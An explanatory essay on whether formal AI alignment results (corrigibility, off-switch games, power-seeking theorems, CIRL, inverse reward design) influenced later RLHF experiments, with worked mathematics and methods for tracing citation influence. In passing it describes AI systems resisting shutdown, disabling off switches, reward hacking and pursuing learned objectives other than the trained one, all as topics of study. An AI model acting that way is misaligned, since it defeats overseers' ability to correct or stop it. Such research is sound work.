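# Which formal results in AI alignment shaped later experiments

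## The formal results of 2015 to 2021 and the practice they are compared with

AI alignment is the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Between 2015 and 2021, a fairly small group of researchers tried to express some of the field's worries mathematically, such as the worry that a capable system might resist shutdown or exploit errors in its stated objective. They wrote definitions, described games between a person and a machine, and proved theorems. Over roughly the same years, other researchers, many of them at companies, worked out how to train language models on human judgements, a method that developers of chat assistants adopted widely. Judging whether the mathematics shaped the experiments requires some knowledge of both.

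### An assistant that writes summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a system at OpenAI to summarize long Reddit posts in a sentence or two. In one post, a nervous young man asks for tips before a first date, a bike ride to the beach. Many summaries of the post would be acceptable and some would be better than others, but nobody has a formula for telling which.

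The assistant's *policy* is the rule by which it acts. Here it assigns a probability, usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$, to every summary $y$ the assistant might write of a post $x$. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A *reward function* $r(x, y)$ gives each summary a number, higher for better. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the average reward.

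Most of the formal work uses a more general setting, the *Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room and the actions are heater on and heater off. The transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describe how the temperature moves after each action, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The problem is then to find the policy that maximizes

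$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The summary writer fits this framework, though a little awkwardly. The state is the post plus the words written so far, and the action is the next token, which is simply added to the end of the text. The reward comes once, when the summary is complete, and Stiennon and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, so there is no discounting. Lambert simplifies further and treats the whole summary as a single action. The model answers a prompt from a dataset, the answer gets a score, and the next prompt does not depend on that answer.

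That version has no transitions, which matters for the comparison with theory because several of the formal results concern agents whose actions change what they can do later, for instance by disabling an off switch. An assistant that writes one summary and stops has no later actions to affect. A system that works through many turns is closer to the general case, and Lambert notes that researchers can model it with a longer horizon.

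### From human judgements to a trained policy

Nobody can write down the reward function for good summaries. Automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, track human opinion poorly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward function from people's judgments.

The practice starts with a supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues took language models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, already trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, and trained them further on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The filtered dataset held 123,169 posts. The resulting model imitates these summaries, and a known weakness of imitation is that its training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym.

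Next, to collect preference comparisons, a labeller reads a post with two candidate summaries and picks the better one. People find picking easier than grading. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked for absolute scores in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the scores were inconsistent. Picks can also be unreliable. In that earlier OpenAI project, labellers chose among four options, and on forum posts they agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick check on accuracy. The 2020 team instructed and monitored its labellers much more closely, and they reached 77% agreement with the researchers on pairs. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so there was probably little room for improvement.

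The comparisons then serve to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which outputs people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues began with a copy of the supervised model and replaced its output with a single number, the score. If $y_w$ is the summary that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one, training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

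The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Because only differences matter, the zero point is arbitrary, and the team chose it so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average. The score is a *proxy reward*, which training raises as a stand-in for what the developer cares about, the quality of the summaries.

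In the last stage reinforcement learning tunes the policy against the reward model. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the same project, gives the scale as one million episodes, each consisting of one post, one summary and one score. Left alone, this process would drift towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores mean little. So the reward includes a second term, the *KL penalty*:

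$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, in this case the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily departures from it count.

### KL divergence

The average of that log ratio, over texts that the tuned policy writes, is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the tuned policy from the reference. For any two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same texts,

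$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

For each text drawn from $P$, take the ratio of its probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. This quantity is the average of the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

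Suppose that for the beach-date post the supervised model writes a plain summary 90% of the time and a gushing one 10% of the time, while the tuned policy writes each half the time. The divergence of the tuned policy from the supervised model is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. (In the other direction it is about 0.37.) If the reward model scores the plain summary 1 and the gushing one 2, the half-and-half policy is optimal when $\beta$ is about 0.46, because the gushing summary's extra penalty then cancels its extra point. With a smaller $\beta$, the optimal policy writes the gushing summary more often, and with a larger one it stays closer to the supervised model.

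Real runs move further than this. In a test with a small model and a simulated labeller, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats. At that divergence, a typical output is about 3,000 times more likely under the tuned policy than under the original, but because the outputs were 24 tokens long, this is a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

Human judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the same stages to general instructions. By 2026, in Lambert's account, RLHF is one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Leading developers run many rounds of such training and do not publish the full details, which limits what outsiders can learn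 about why they chose a design.

### Four kinds of formal work

People in the field use "formal" for several rather different things, and an experimenter can take something different from each.

A **theorem** follows by proof from stated assumptions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved theorems about which actions are optimal across many reward functions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proved that certain learning algorithms do not learn to avoid interruption. An experimenter can check whether the assumptions hold in a real system, or whether the conclusion is still true when they don't.

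A **model or game** specifies the players and what each knows, can do and gains. It is not itself true or false, but one can prove theorems about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), from the same Berkeley group, a robot chooses between acting at once and letting a person decide whether to switch it off. Someone could build either game as a training environment without using the proofs.

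A **definition** states what a term means precisely enough to check whether a system satisfies it. For example, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is an agent that picks at random from its best-scoring options, whereas an ordinary maximizer takes the single best. Corrigibility, roughly the property of tolerating or assisting correction, is a borderline case. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stated a set of intuitive requirements and analysed utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) that might meet them, but could not show that any function met them all. Nayebi (2026) restates the requirements as a numbered definition with five clauses, the first of which requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button.

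A **conceptual framework** offers distinctions and names but no theorems. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, distinguished the objective that training rewards from the objective that a trained network may come to pursue. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) defend such work in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They urge caution about phenomena that nobody has yet formalized or cleanly observed, but argue that "pre-formal" analysis must come before severe risks appear, partly because nobody can formally verify what a current neural network will do.

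Surveys tend to group proofs with other kinds of theoretical work. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and classed work as theoretical if it rested on proofs, philosophical argument, literature review or an untested conceptual framework. About 10% of the papers presented algorithms with analytical proofs, often without an experiment. That figure is not the share of theorems in alignment research.

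 The review left out most preprints and all forum discussions, and much of the theory first appeared there.

### Where the questions came from

Three of the ideas began as informal worries at nonprofit or similar institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked closely with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. In *New paper* (2014), MIRI announced corrigibility as a new problem area in what it then called Friendly AI research. Mild optimization, the search for agents that do not push an objective to its extreme, also began at MIRI. The institute's *New paper* (2015), which introduced Taylor's quantilizers, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals all give an agent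 reason to acquire resources and stay switched on. Steve Omohundro argued for it in prose in 2008, Nick Bostrom of FHI named it in 2012, and university researchers produced the power-seeking theorems years later.

MIRI also produced mathematics with no obvious link to machine learning practice. Its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein), includes the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm for doing this.

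Other results have academic roots. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning extends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour and was the subject of a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The study of imperfect rewards borrows from economics. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the designer as a principal who gives an agent incomplete instructions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) appeared a year after the period but supplied the definition of reward hacking that the earlier work lacked. The shutdown results have mixed origins, since Orseau worked at the company DeepMind, while Armstrong was at FHI and had also co-written the corrigibility paper.

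| Year | Result | Authors and institution | Kind | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Corrigibility | Soares and colleagues; MIRI and FHI | Requirements, with analysis of utility functions | No proposal examined provably meets every requirement for safe shutdown |
| 2015 | Quantilizers | Taylor; MIRI | Definition and theorem | Sampling from the top fraction $q$ of ordinary actions limits expected harm to $1/q$ times the ordinary level |
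| 2016 | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; UC Berkeley | Game, with theorems | A robot can share a person's reward while having to learn what it is |
| 2016 | Safe interruptibility | Orseau and Armstrong; DeepMind and FHI | Definition and theorems | Some learning algorithms do not learn to avoid interruption |
| 2016 | Off-switch game | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; UC Berkeley | Game, with theorems | A robot unsure of a rational person's wishes has reason to leave the off switch working |
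| 2016 | Logical induction | Garrabrant and colleagues; MIRI | Definition, algorithm and theorems | Probabilities for unproved statements can withstand every efficient betting strategy |
| 2019 | Learned optimization | Hubinger and colleagues; MIRI and collaborators | Conceptual framework | A trained network may pursue an objective other than the one that training rewards |
| 2020 | Incomplete proxy rewards | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell; UC Berkeley | Model and theorems | Under stated conditions, optimizing a reward that omits things people value makes them worse off |
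| 2021 | Power-seeking theorems | Turner and colleagues; Oregon State University, UC Berkeley and others | Theorems | In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open |
| 2022 | Reward hacking | Skalse and colleagues; Oxford, Cambridge and Montreal | Definition and theorems | Proxies that can never rise while the true reward falls are very rare |

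## How to tell use of a formal result from a shared intuition

Later experiments covered the same subjects as many formal results from 2015 to 2021. For instance, some researchers proved theorems about shutdown, and others tested whether language models resist it. This overlap is weak evidence that the theorems led to the tests, because the worry that AI systems would resist shutdown is older than the theorems. An experimenter could have taken it from Omohundro's 2008 prose argument or from a film.

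### Six grades of influence

| Grade | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Later work takes over a definition, equation, algorithm or theorem, and would have been different without it | Delete the formal result, and part of the method, measurement or analysis goes with it |
| Tested prediction | Researchers set up an experiment to check something the formal result implies | Delete the result, and the hypothesis goes; some possible outcome would count against the prediction |
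| Borrowed problem | Later work takes the question, vocabulary or motivation but not the mathematics | Delete the mathematics but keep the question in words, and the method and analysis stay as they were |
| Later explanation | Researchers use the formal result to analyse a practice that already existed | The practice came first and needs nothing from the result; only the analysis does |
| Independent arrival | The practice resembles the formal result but came from another literature or a practical need | The practice does not depend on the alignment work, and there is a plausible other source |
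| Little used | The formal result has few or no experimental descendants that anyone can find | A search turns up few or no experiments that fit the grades above |

The grades describe kinds of influence and are not ranked by size. A borrowed problem can occupy researchers for years, while direct use may amount to one line of algebra. For *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked researchers how much particular references had influenced their papers. The top answer on the scale was that the reference had motivated the entire project, one step above influencing the choice of theory or method. The same formal result can also get different grades for different later papers. "Little used" is the least certain grade, because it depends on how well someone has searched, and work inside companies often leaves nothing to find.

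Scholars who study *citation function*, the purpose for which an author cites a work, make some of the same distinctions. *SemanticCite* (2025), a paper on automated citation checking, has one class for methods that the new work uses or adapts and another for work that directly inspired the research problem. These classes are close to direct use and borrowed problem. Citation schemes have no class for independent arrival, though, because the later paper may not cite the earlier one.

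### The removal test

The main test of whether a later paper used a formal result is to imagine the paper without the result and check which parts could still be carried out as described. The test works best when applied separately to the method (what the researchers built or trained), the measurement (what they counted or scored) and the analysis (how they got from the scores to a conclusion).

The summary-writing system of Stiennon and colleagues directly used a formula from statistics, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in the second term of its reward. Without it, the team would have had to train on the reward model's score alone or find another way to restrain the policy. This doesn't show that the team used any formal result from alignment. Whether removing the quantilizer would change anything is a separate question, covered in "KL penalties and quantilizers".

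One easy mistake is to delete the topic along with the theorem, which makes every paper on that topic appear to depend on the theorem. The deletion should cover only the mathematics. Another is to forget that the experimenters might have used a substitute for the deleted result. For example, a paper might measure "harm" with an alignment theorist's equation that is simply an average loss, which any statistician would have written down. Deleting the theorist's version would remove a reference and perhaps a symbol, but the experimenters would still report the same number.

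### Dates, references and older literature

The removal test can show that a paper needs a formula, but not where the formula came from. Dates are the simplest evidence for that. If a practice came before a formal result, it can't have been derived from that result. The relevant dates are those of the first preprint, talk or blog post, which may come well before formal publication.

Papers that appear at nearly the same time need more care. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that simultaneous discovery is not rare in science, and *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) gives many examples among Nobel Prize-winning papers. Of 80 papers the researchers annotated, 34 mentioned a counterpart from an independent team. Prize-winning science is an unusual sample, so I would not assume the same proportion in alignment. *The survival of scientific stylization*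 (2023) offers a workable definition of "twin papers" as those with no authors in common, the same publication year, and at least half of their references in common. The shared reading probably explains some of the coincidence.

Even when the theorem clearly predates the experiment, the experimenters may have learned of it late in the project. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that researchers had discovered only about 58% of their references before a project began or in its early period. They found the rest during analysis, writing or peer review, after making many of the main choices.

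Where a citation appears in a paper helps a little in telling whether the paper used the cited result. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), by Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, trained annotators labeled 1,969 citations in papers on natural language processing. Of the 365 citations to something the citing paper used, 98% were essential to understanding its contribution. Of the 98 that supplied motivation, 93% only positioned the paper among other work. The team then ran a classifier on 134,127 citations and found that background citations were concentrated in introductions and related-work sections, while citations to something the paper used were concentrated in methods and evaluation sections.

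So a theorem cited in the methods section is a better candidate for direct use than one cited in the opening paragraph, but this is only a rule of thumb. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.59, and it had particular trouble when the citing sentence did not make the purpose of the citation clear. In one example, the citing sentence seems to mention the image database ImageNet as background, and only the sentence before it shows that the authors built their own dataset on ImageNet. Repeated mentions of a work may be a better clue. *Measuring academic influence* (Zhu, Turney and colleagues, 2015) asked researchers to mark the essential references in their own papers. The strongest individual predictors of these were how often a paper mentioned a work and in how many sections.

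The last check is whether an older literature outside alignment could have supplied the idea. The more general the idea, the less a match with an alignment paper proves. *Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of models that scientists in different fields rediscovered, counts a rediscovery only if the later scientists reached the same thing in the same way. By that strict standard, two penalties that both discourage extreme behaviour are only a loose match. If they also share the same formula and the same odd constant, the match is close, which makes borrowing more likely but does not prove it. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) recounts how the Bernoulli numbers, a very specific sequence, appeared at about the same time in two very different cultures, which some historians consider independent discoveries.

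### Two invented cases

Suppose a theorem from 2018 shows that an agent unsure of its instructions should stop asking and act on its best guess once a question takes more than a certain amount of the user's time. In 2024 a team gives a chat assistant 500 office tasks with ambiguous instructions and counts how often it asks before acting. The paper cites the theorem once, in the introduction, to explain why asking matters.

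The 500 tasks, the count and the statistics would all be the same without the theorem, so the study does not use it directly. Nor does the study test a prediction of the theorem, because the team never varied the cost of a question, so no result could have been evidence about the threshold. At most, the team took the problem from the theorem, and even that is doubtful, since anyone who designs office software might wonder how often an assistant should ask questions.

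Now suppose that the team calculates the threshold for each task, varies the penalty for asking a question, and checks whether the assistant stops asking where the theorem implies it should. The experiment now tests a prediction and uses the theorem's formula directly, though the only citation is still in the introduction. A reader who went by the position of the citation would grade the two versions the same.

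In the other case there is no citation at all. In 2017, alignment theorists prove a bound on the losses of an agent that scores each action by

$$\bar{r} - k s,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of several estimates of the reward and $s$ is their standard deviation. With $k = 2$, an action with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 2. It loses to a duller action with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 5. In 2022, engineers publish a warehouse robot that uses the same formula, and they cite no alignment work.

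The robot plainly needs the formula, but that doesn't show whether the engineers got it from the theorists. The dates make this possible, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from an average is a long-established form of caution in statistics and finance, which suggests they didn't. Without more evidence, the best grade is independent arrival.

The value of $k$ could change that. If the theorists had derived 1.79 for five estimates, and the robot's code used the same value without explanation, unacknowledged direct use would be the better guess. A line thanking one of the theorists would also be evidence of use. If someone later used the 2017 bound to explain why the robot so seldom drops things, that would count as later explanation, regardless of where the rule came from.

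### Why citation counts mislead

Counting how often experimental papers cite each formal result would take much less work, and the counts carry some information. In a survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, 9,380 authors from many fields rated the influence of 17,154 references in their own 2015 papers. The estimated chance that a reference had major influence rose from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 20.6% for a work with 10,000. But even for such a heavily cited work, about four in five citations reflect less than major influence. Overall, respondents rated 54% of references as having minor or very minor influence. The lowest option, that the paper "would've been very similar without this reference", was itself a removal test.

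Zhu and colleagues used a stricter criterion, asking for references without which the work would not have been possible. Forty volunteers, 30 of them computer scientists, contributed 100 papers and marked 322 of 3,143 references (10.3%, or 3.2 per paper). The form told them that most papers rest on one to four essential references, which may well have pulled their answers into that range, so I treat the exact share with some suspicion.

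Some of the other citations are ritual, included because readers expect to see a well-known work. Zhu and colleagues recount an extreme case in which more than 300 papers cited an article by the computer scientist Gerard Salton that does not exist. Somebody had mixed up the references to two real articles.

Citation counts can also be too low. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) searched for papers that name an idea without citing the work that introduced it. Across 343 topics in physics, they estimated 0.98 of these hidden citations for every explicit one, though they call their figures for individual papers provisional. They found a similar pattern in computer science. In most of the topics they examined closely, around 60% of the hidden citations came with a reference to another paper that did cite the original, so it is worth checking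 the reference lists of the papers a work cites. Their method relies on distinctive names, so it could detect a mention of "corrigibility" without a reference but would miss an equation used without its name.

People also spread ideas without citing anything. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, researchers relied more on colleagues and talks early in a project, when references tend to have the most influence, and more on database searches later. A theorist who joins a company's training team might bring a way of thinking about rewards and never cite a theorem. Alignment may be especially prone to this. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, noted that many of the field's interesting ideas appear only in preprints, blog posts or blog comments, and thought this made reinvention more likely.

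### Bibliometric studies of AI safety

Several researchers have used bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to answer other questions about AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They selected 6,442 papers on either subject, by 20,690 authors, from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

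Co-authorship is a sensible way to look for influence that passes between researchers, but Roytburg and Miller separate safety from ethics, not theory from experiment. Their safety keywords include "corrigibility", "shutdown problem" and "reward hacking", so a theorem about shutdown and a shutdown test on a language model fall in the same group. Their data also start after most of the formal results had appeared, and they acknowledge that co-authorship misses influence that citations can capture.

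Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh came closer in one respect, because they assessed the full text of the papers in their review. They also used *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as one of 11 influential seed papers from which to find others. But they sorted their 383 papers by the risk addressed and the kind of method, and two papers can share a category even if neither influenced the other. Under "lack of control enforcement", for example, they cite both *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and a method for training language models to follow instructions using human feedback.

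Juric and colleagues ran keyword searches in 11 areas, including value alignment, reward hacking and interruptibility, for papers from 1985 to 2019. The searches returned many results (the keyword "machine learning" alone occurred 3,052 times), and the researchers did not read them all. Such counts can show that interest in a topic grew, but not what caused the growth.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot with much closer reading, but it covered only 10 of at least 30 planned papers, all coded by one person. The coding concerned research practice and found, for example, that none of the 10 cited any independent verification of its central claim. Tracing where methods came from would take similar reading, with different questions and many more papers.

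### The objection that nobody can rerun history

Nobody can observe what a paper would have been like without a particular theorem, and asking its authors only partly solves the problem. Zhu and colleagues define an influential reference as one that the citing authors say was influential, and they know of no more reliable method. But they acknowledge that authors may credit a paper because it is respected, overlook an influence, or prefer not to admit one. Outside readers are in a worse position because they don't normally have access to the authors' intentions.

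Simultaneous discovery makes the objection stronger. If the theorists of 2016 had worked on something else, another group might have published the same theorem in 2017, and a later experiment might have come out the same. Under a literal reading of the counterfactual, the theorem would then have had no influence on the experiment, even though the methods section uses its equations throughout.

I think the objection is correct about history, but the removal test needs less evidence because it concerns a document. Anyone can check whether a described method still works without a given equation, and readers who disagree can point to the relevant line. Together with the dates and a search of older literature, the test supports the limited claim that the later work relies on this mathematics, that the researchers could have got it from this source, and that nobody has pointed to an equally good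 alternative. It does not show whether the field would have found the same thing a year later.

If a method still makes sense without the alignment result and an old textbook contains the formula, the published record gives no reason to credit that result. Someone on the team may still have got the idea from a conversation with a theorist. Interviews, early drafts or acknowledgements might show this, and where they exist they should usually count for more than the reference list.

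## Reward modelling and the theory of cooperative reward learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) both address the case where a person wants something from a machine but cannot write it down as a reward function. CIRL appeared in 2016, and the paper that scaled learning from human comparisons up to deep neural networks followed in June 2017, so the later work could have drawn on CIRL. Judging whether it did requires examining the game that CIRL defines in some detail.

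### The game

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, which it assumes is close to optimal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using this method to give robots their goals. First, a robot that learns from someone's morning routine that coffee is valuable could end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot always maximize the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that a robot learns inefficiently from watching someone make coffee efficiently. Someone who wanted to teach the robot would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first cups were bad.

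CIRL therefore treats the human as a second player. The game has a set of world states $s$, a set of actions for each player, and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that depend on what both of them do. It also has a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters. At the start, chance picks a state and a parameter $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. At every step both see the state, both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. An optimal pair of policies maximizes

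$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

Because the payoff is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nothing in the reward mentions either activity.

When two cooperating players hold different information, the known algorithms for finding an optimal pair take doubly exponential time in general. The paper's first theorem reduces this game to a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole state. This agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees whatever both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if $\theta$ is this, do that". The coordinator can see everything except $\theta$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. For example, a game with 100 world states and 10 possible parameters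 becomes a problem with 1,000 states. The theorem also implies that, in some optimal pair, the robot needs to remember nothing about the past except its current belief about $\theta$.

POMDPs are hard to solve too, and this one has a very large set of actions because the coordinator chooses among whole rules for how the human acts. The reduction also assumes that somebody can program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this is infeasible with a real person, but thought the solution might still help train people to be better teachers.

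### Why an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

The result most obviously relevant to practice concerns demonstrations, and its proof uses a small example. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially believes that every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

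Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 0.02 less. The same robot then concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5, which is slightly wrong, and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51.

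Making one of each is the human's best choice when its total of 51 exceeds both $92\theta$, the total for all paperclips, and $92(1-\theta)$, the total for all staples. This holds for $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554, whereas a pure expert would make one of each only at $\theta = 0.5$. So even when the robot is built to learn from experts, the human's best response is sometimes to depart from expert behaviour.

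The team also tested this in simulation, on a grid with patches of high and low reward. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot acted alone. The expert policy went straight to the best patch and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that patch's location. An instructive policy gave up some reward to show more of the map and visited both good patches. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that learned from the instructive policy came closer to the best achievable reward. No people took part, so the experiment tests the mathematics and gives little evidence of how people actually teach.

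### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes the same attitude to a reward function that somebody has already written, treating it as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the environments she had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only those kinds of terrain, but it later meets lava. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

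The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let $w$ be a list of weights on features such as grass and lava, and let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters in training when it follows the written reward $\tilde{w}$. The robot's belief about the true weights is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w),$$

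where $\beta$ says how good the designer is at writing rewards and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written.

Training contains no lava, so the lava entry is zero in $\tilde{\phi}$ and in every alternative in $\tilde{Z}(w)$. The weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the written reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, whatever weight Alice gave it. The robot then samples possible weights and plans for the worst of them. If some of those weights make lava terrible, the robot avoids it.

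In the experiments, this robot entered lava less often than one that optimized the written reward. It also did better on maps where two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed, a simple model of reward hacking. Both robots did worse when Alice defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the other because its inference relied on the classifier's labels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Planning for the worst case would also make the robot avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. The method needs linear rewards and has to solve a planning problem during inference, and the experiments did not test its model of designers' mistakes on human designers.

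Within a year, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author, and his colleagues extended the mathematics in two papers that both depend on the 2017 definition. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method treats each one as an observation in the sense of that definition and combines them into a single reward that generalizes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the inference problem and its notation, in which a proxy approximately optimizes a true reward that the designer knows only implicitly.

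### The older literature behind RLHF

The training method that chat assistants use has a different origin. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents in simulated robotics and Atari games without access to the score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A network learned to assign rewards whose sum over each clip predicted these choices, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on those rewards. The three processes ran at the same time, so the comparisons reflected the agent's current behaviour.

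On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, but with 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent made substantial progress on most of the seven games. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro, where people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, but never got past the first level of Qbert. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. The team estimated that one Atari game required about \$36 of labour, at the US minimum wage, and about \$25 of computing.

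A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright without a built-in score, using 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout it, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the basic approach of Riad Akrour and colleagues, who published in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. They also discuss TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009 for training agents on a person's feedback. In 2013, Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz published a survey of existing work on preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues turn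 reward differences into choice probabilities using the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952.

The new contribution was scale. Akrour's group had worked with at most four degrees of freedom in continuous tasks and assumed the reward was linear in hand-chosen features. Wilson's group had used synthetic feedback drawn from their own model. The 2017 agents had dozens of degrees of freedom or learned from raw game screens, and non-experts supplied the judgements. Because the clips were short, the team could gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human effort. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes the work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep networks.

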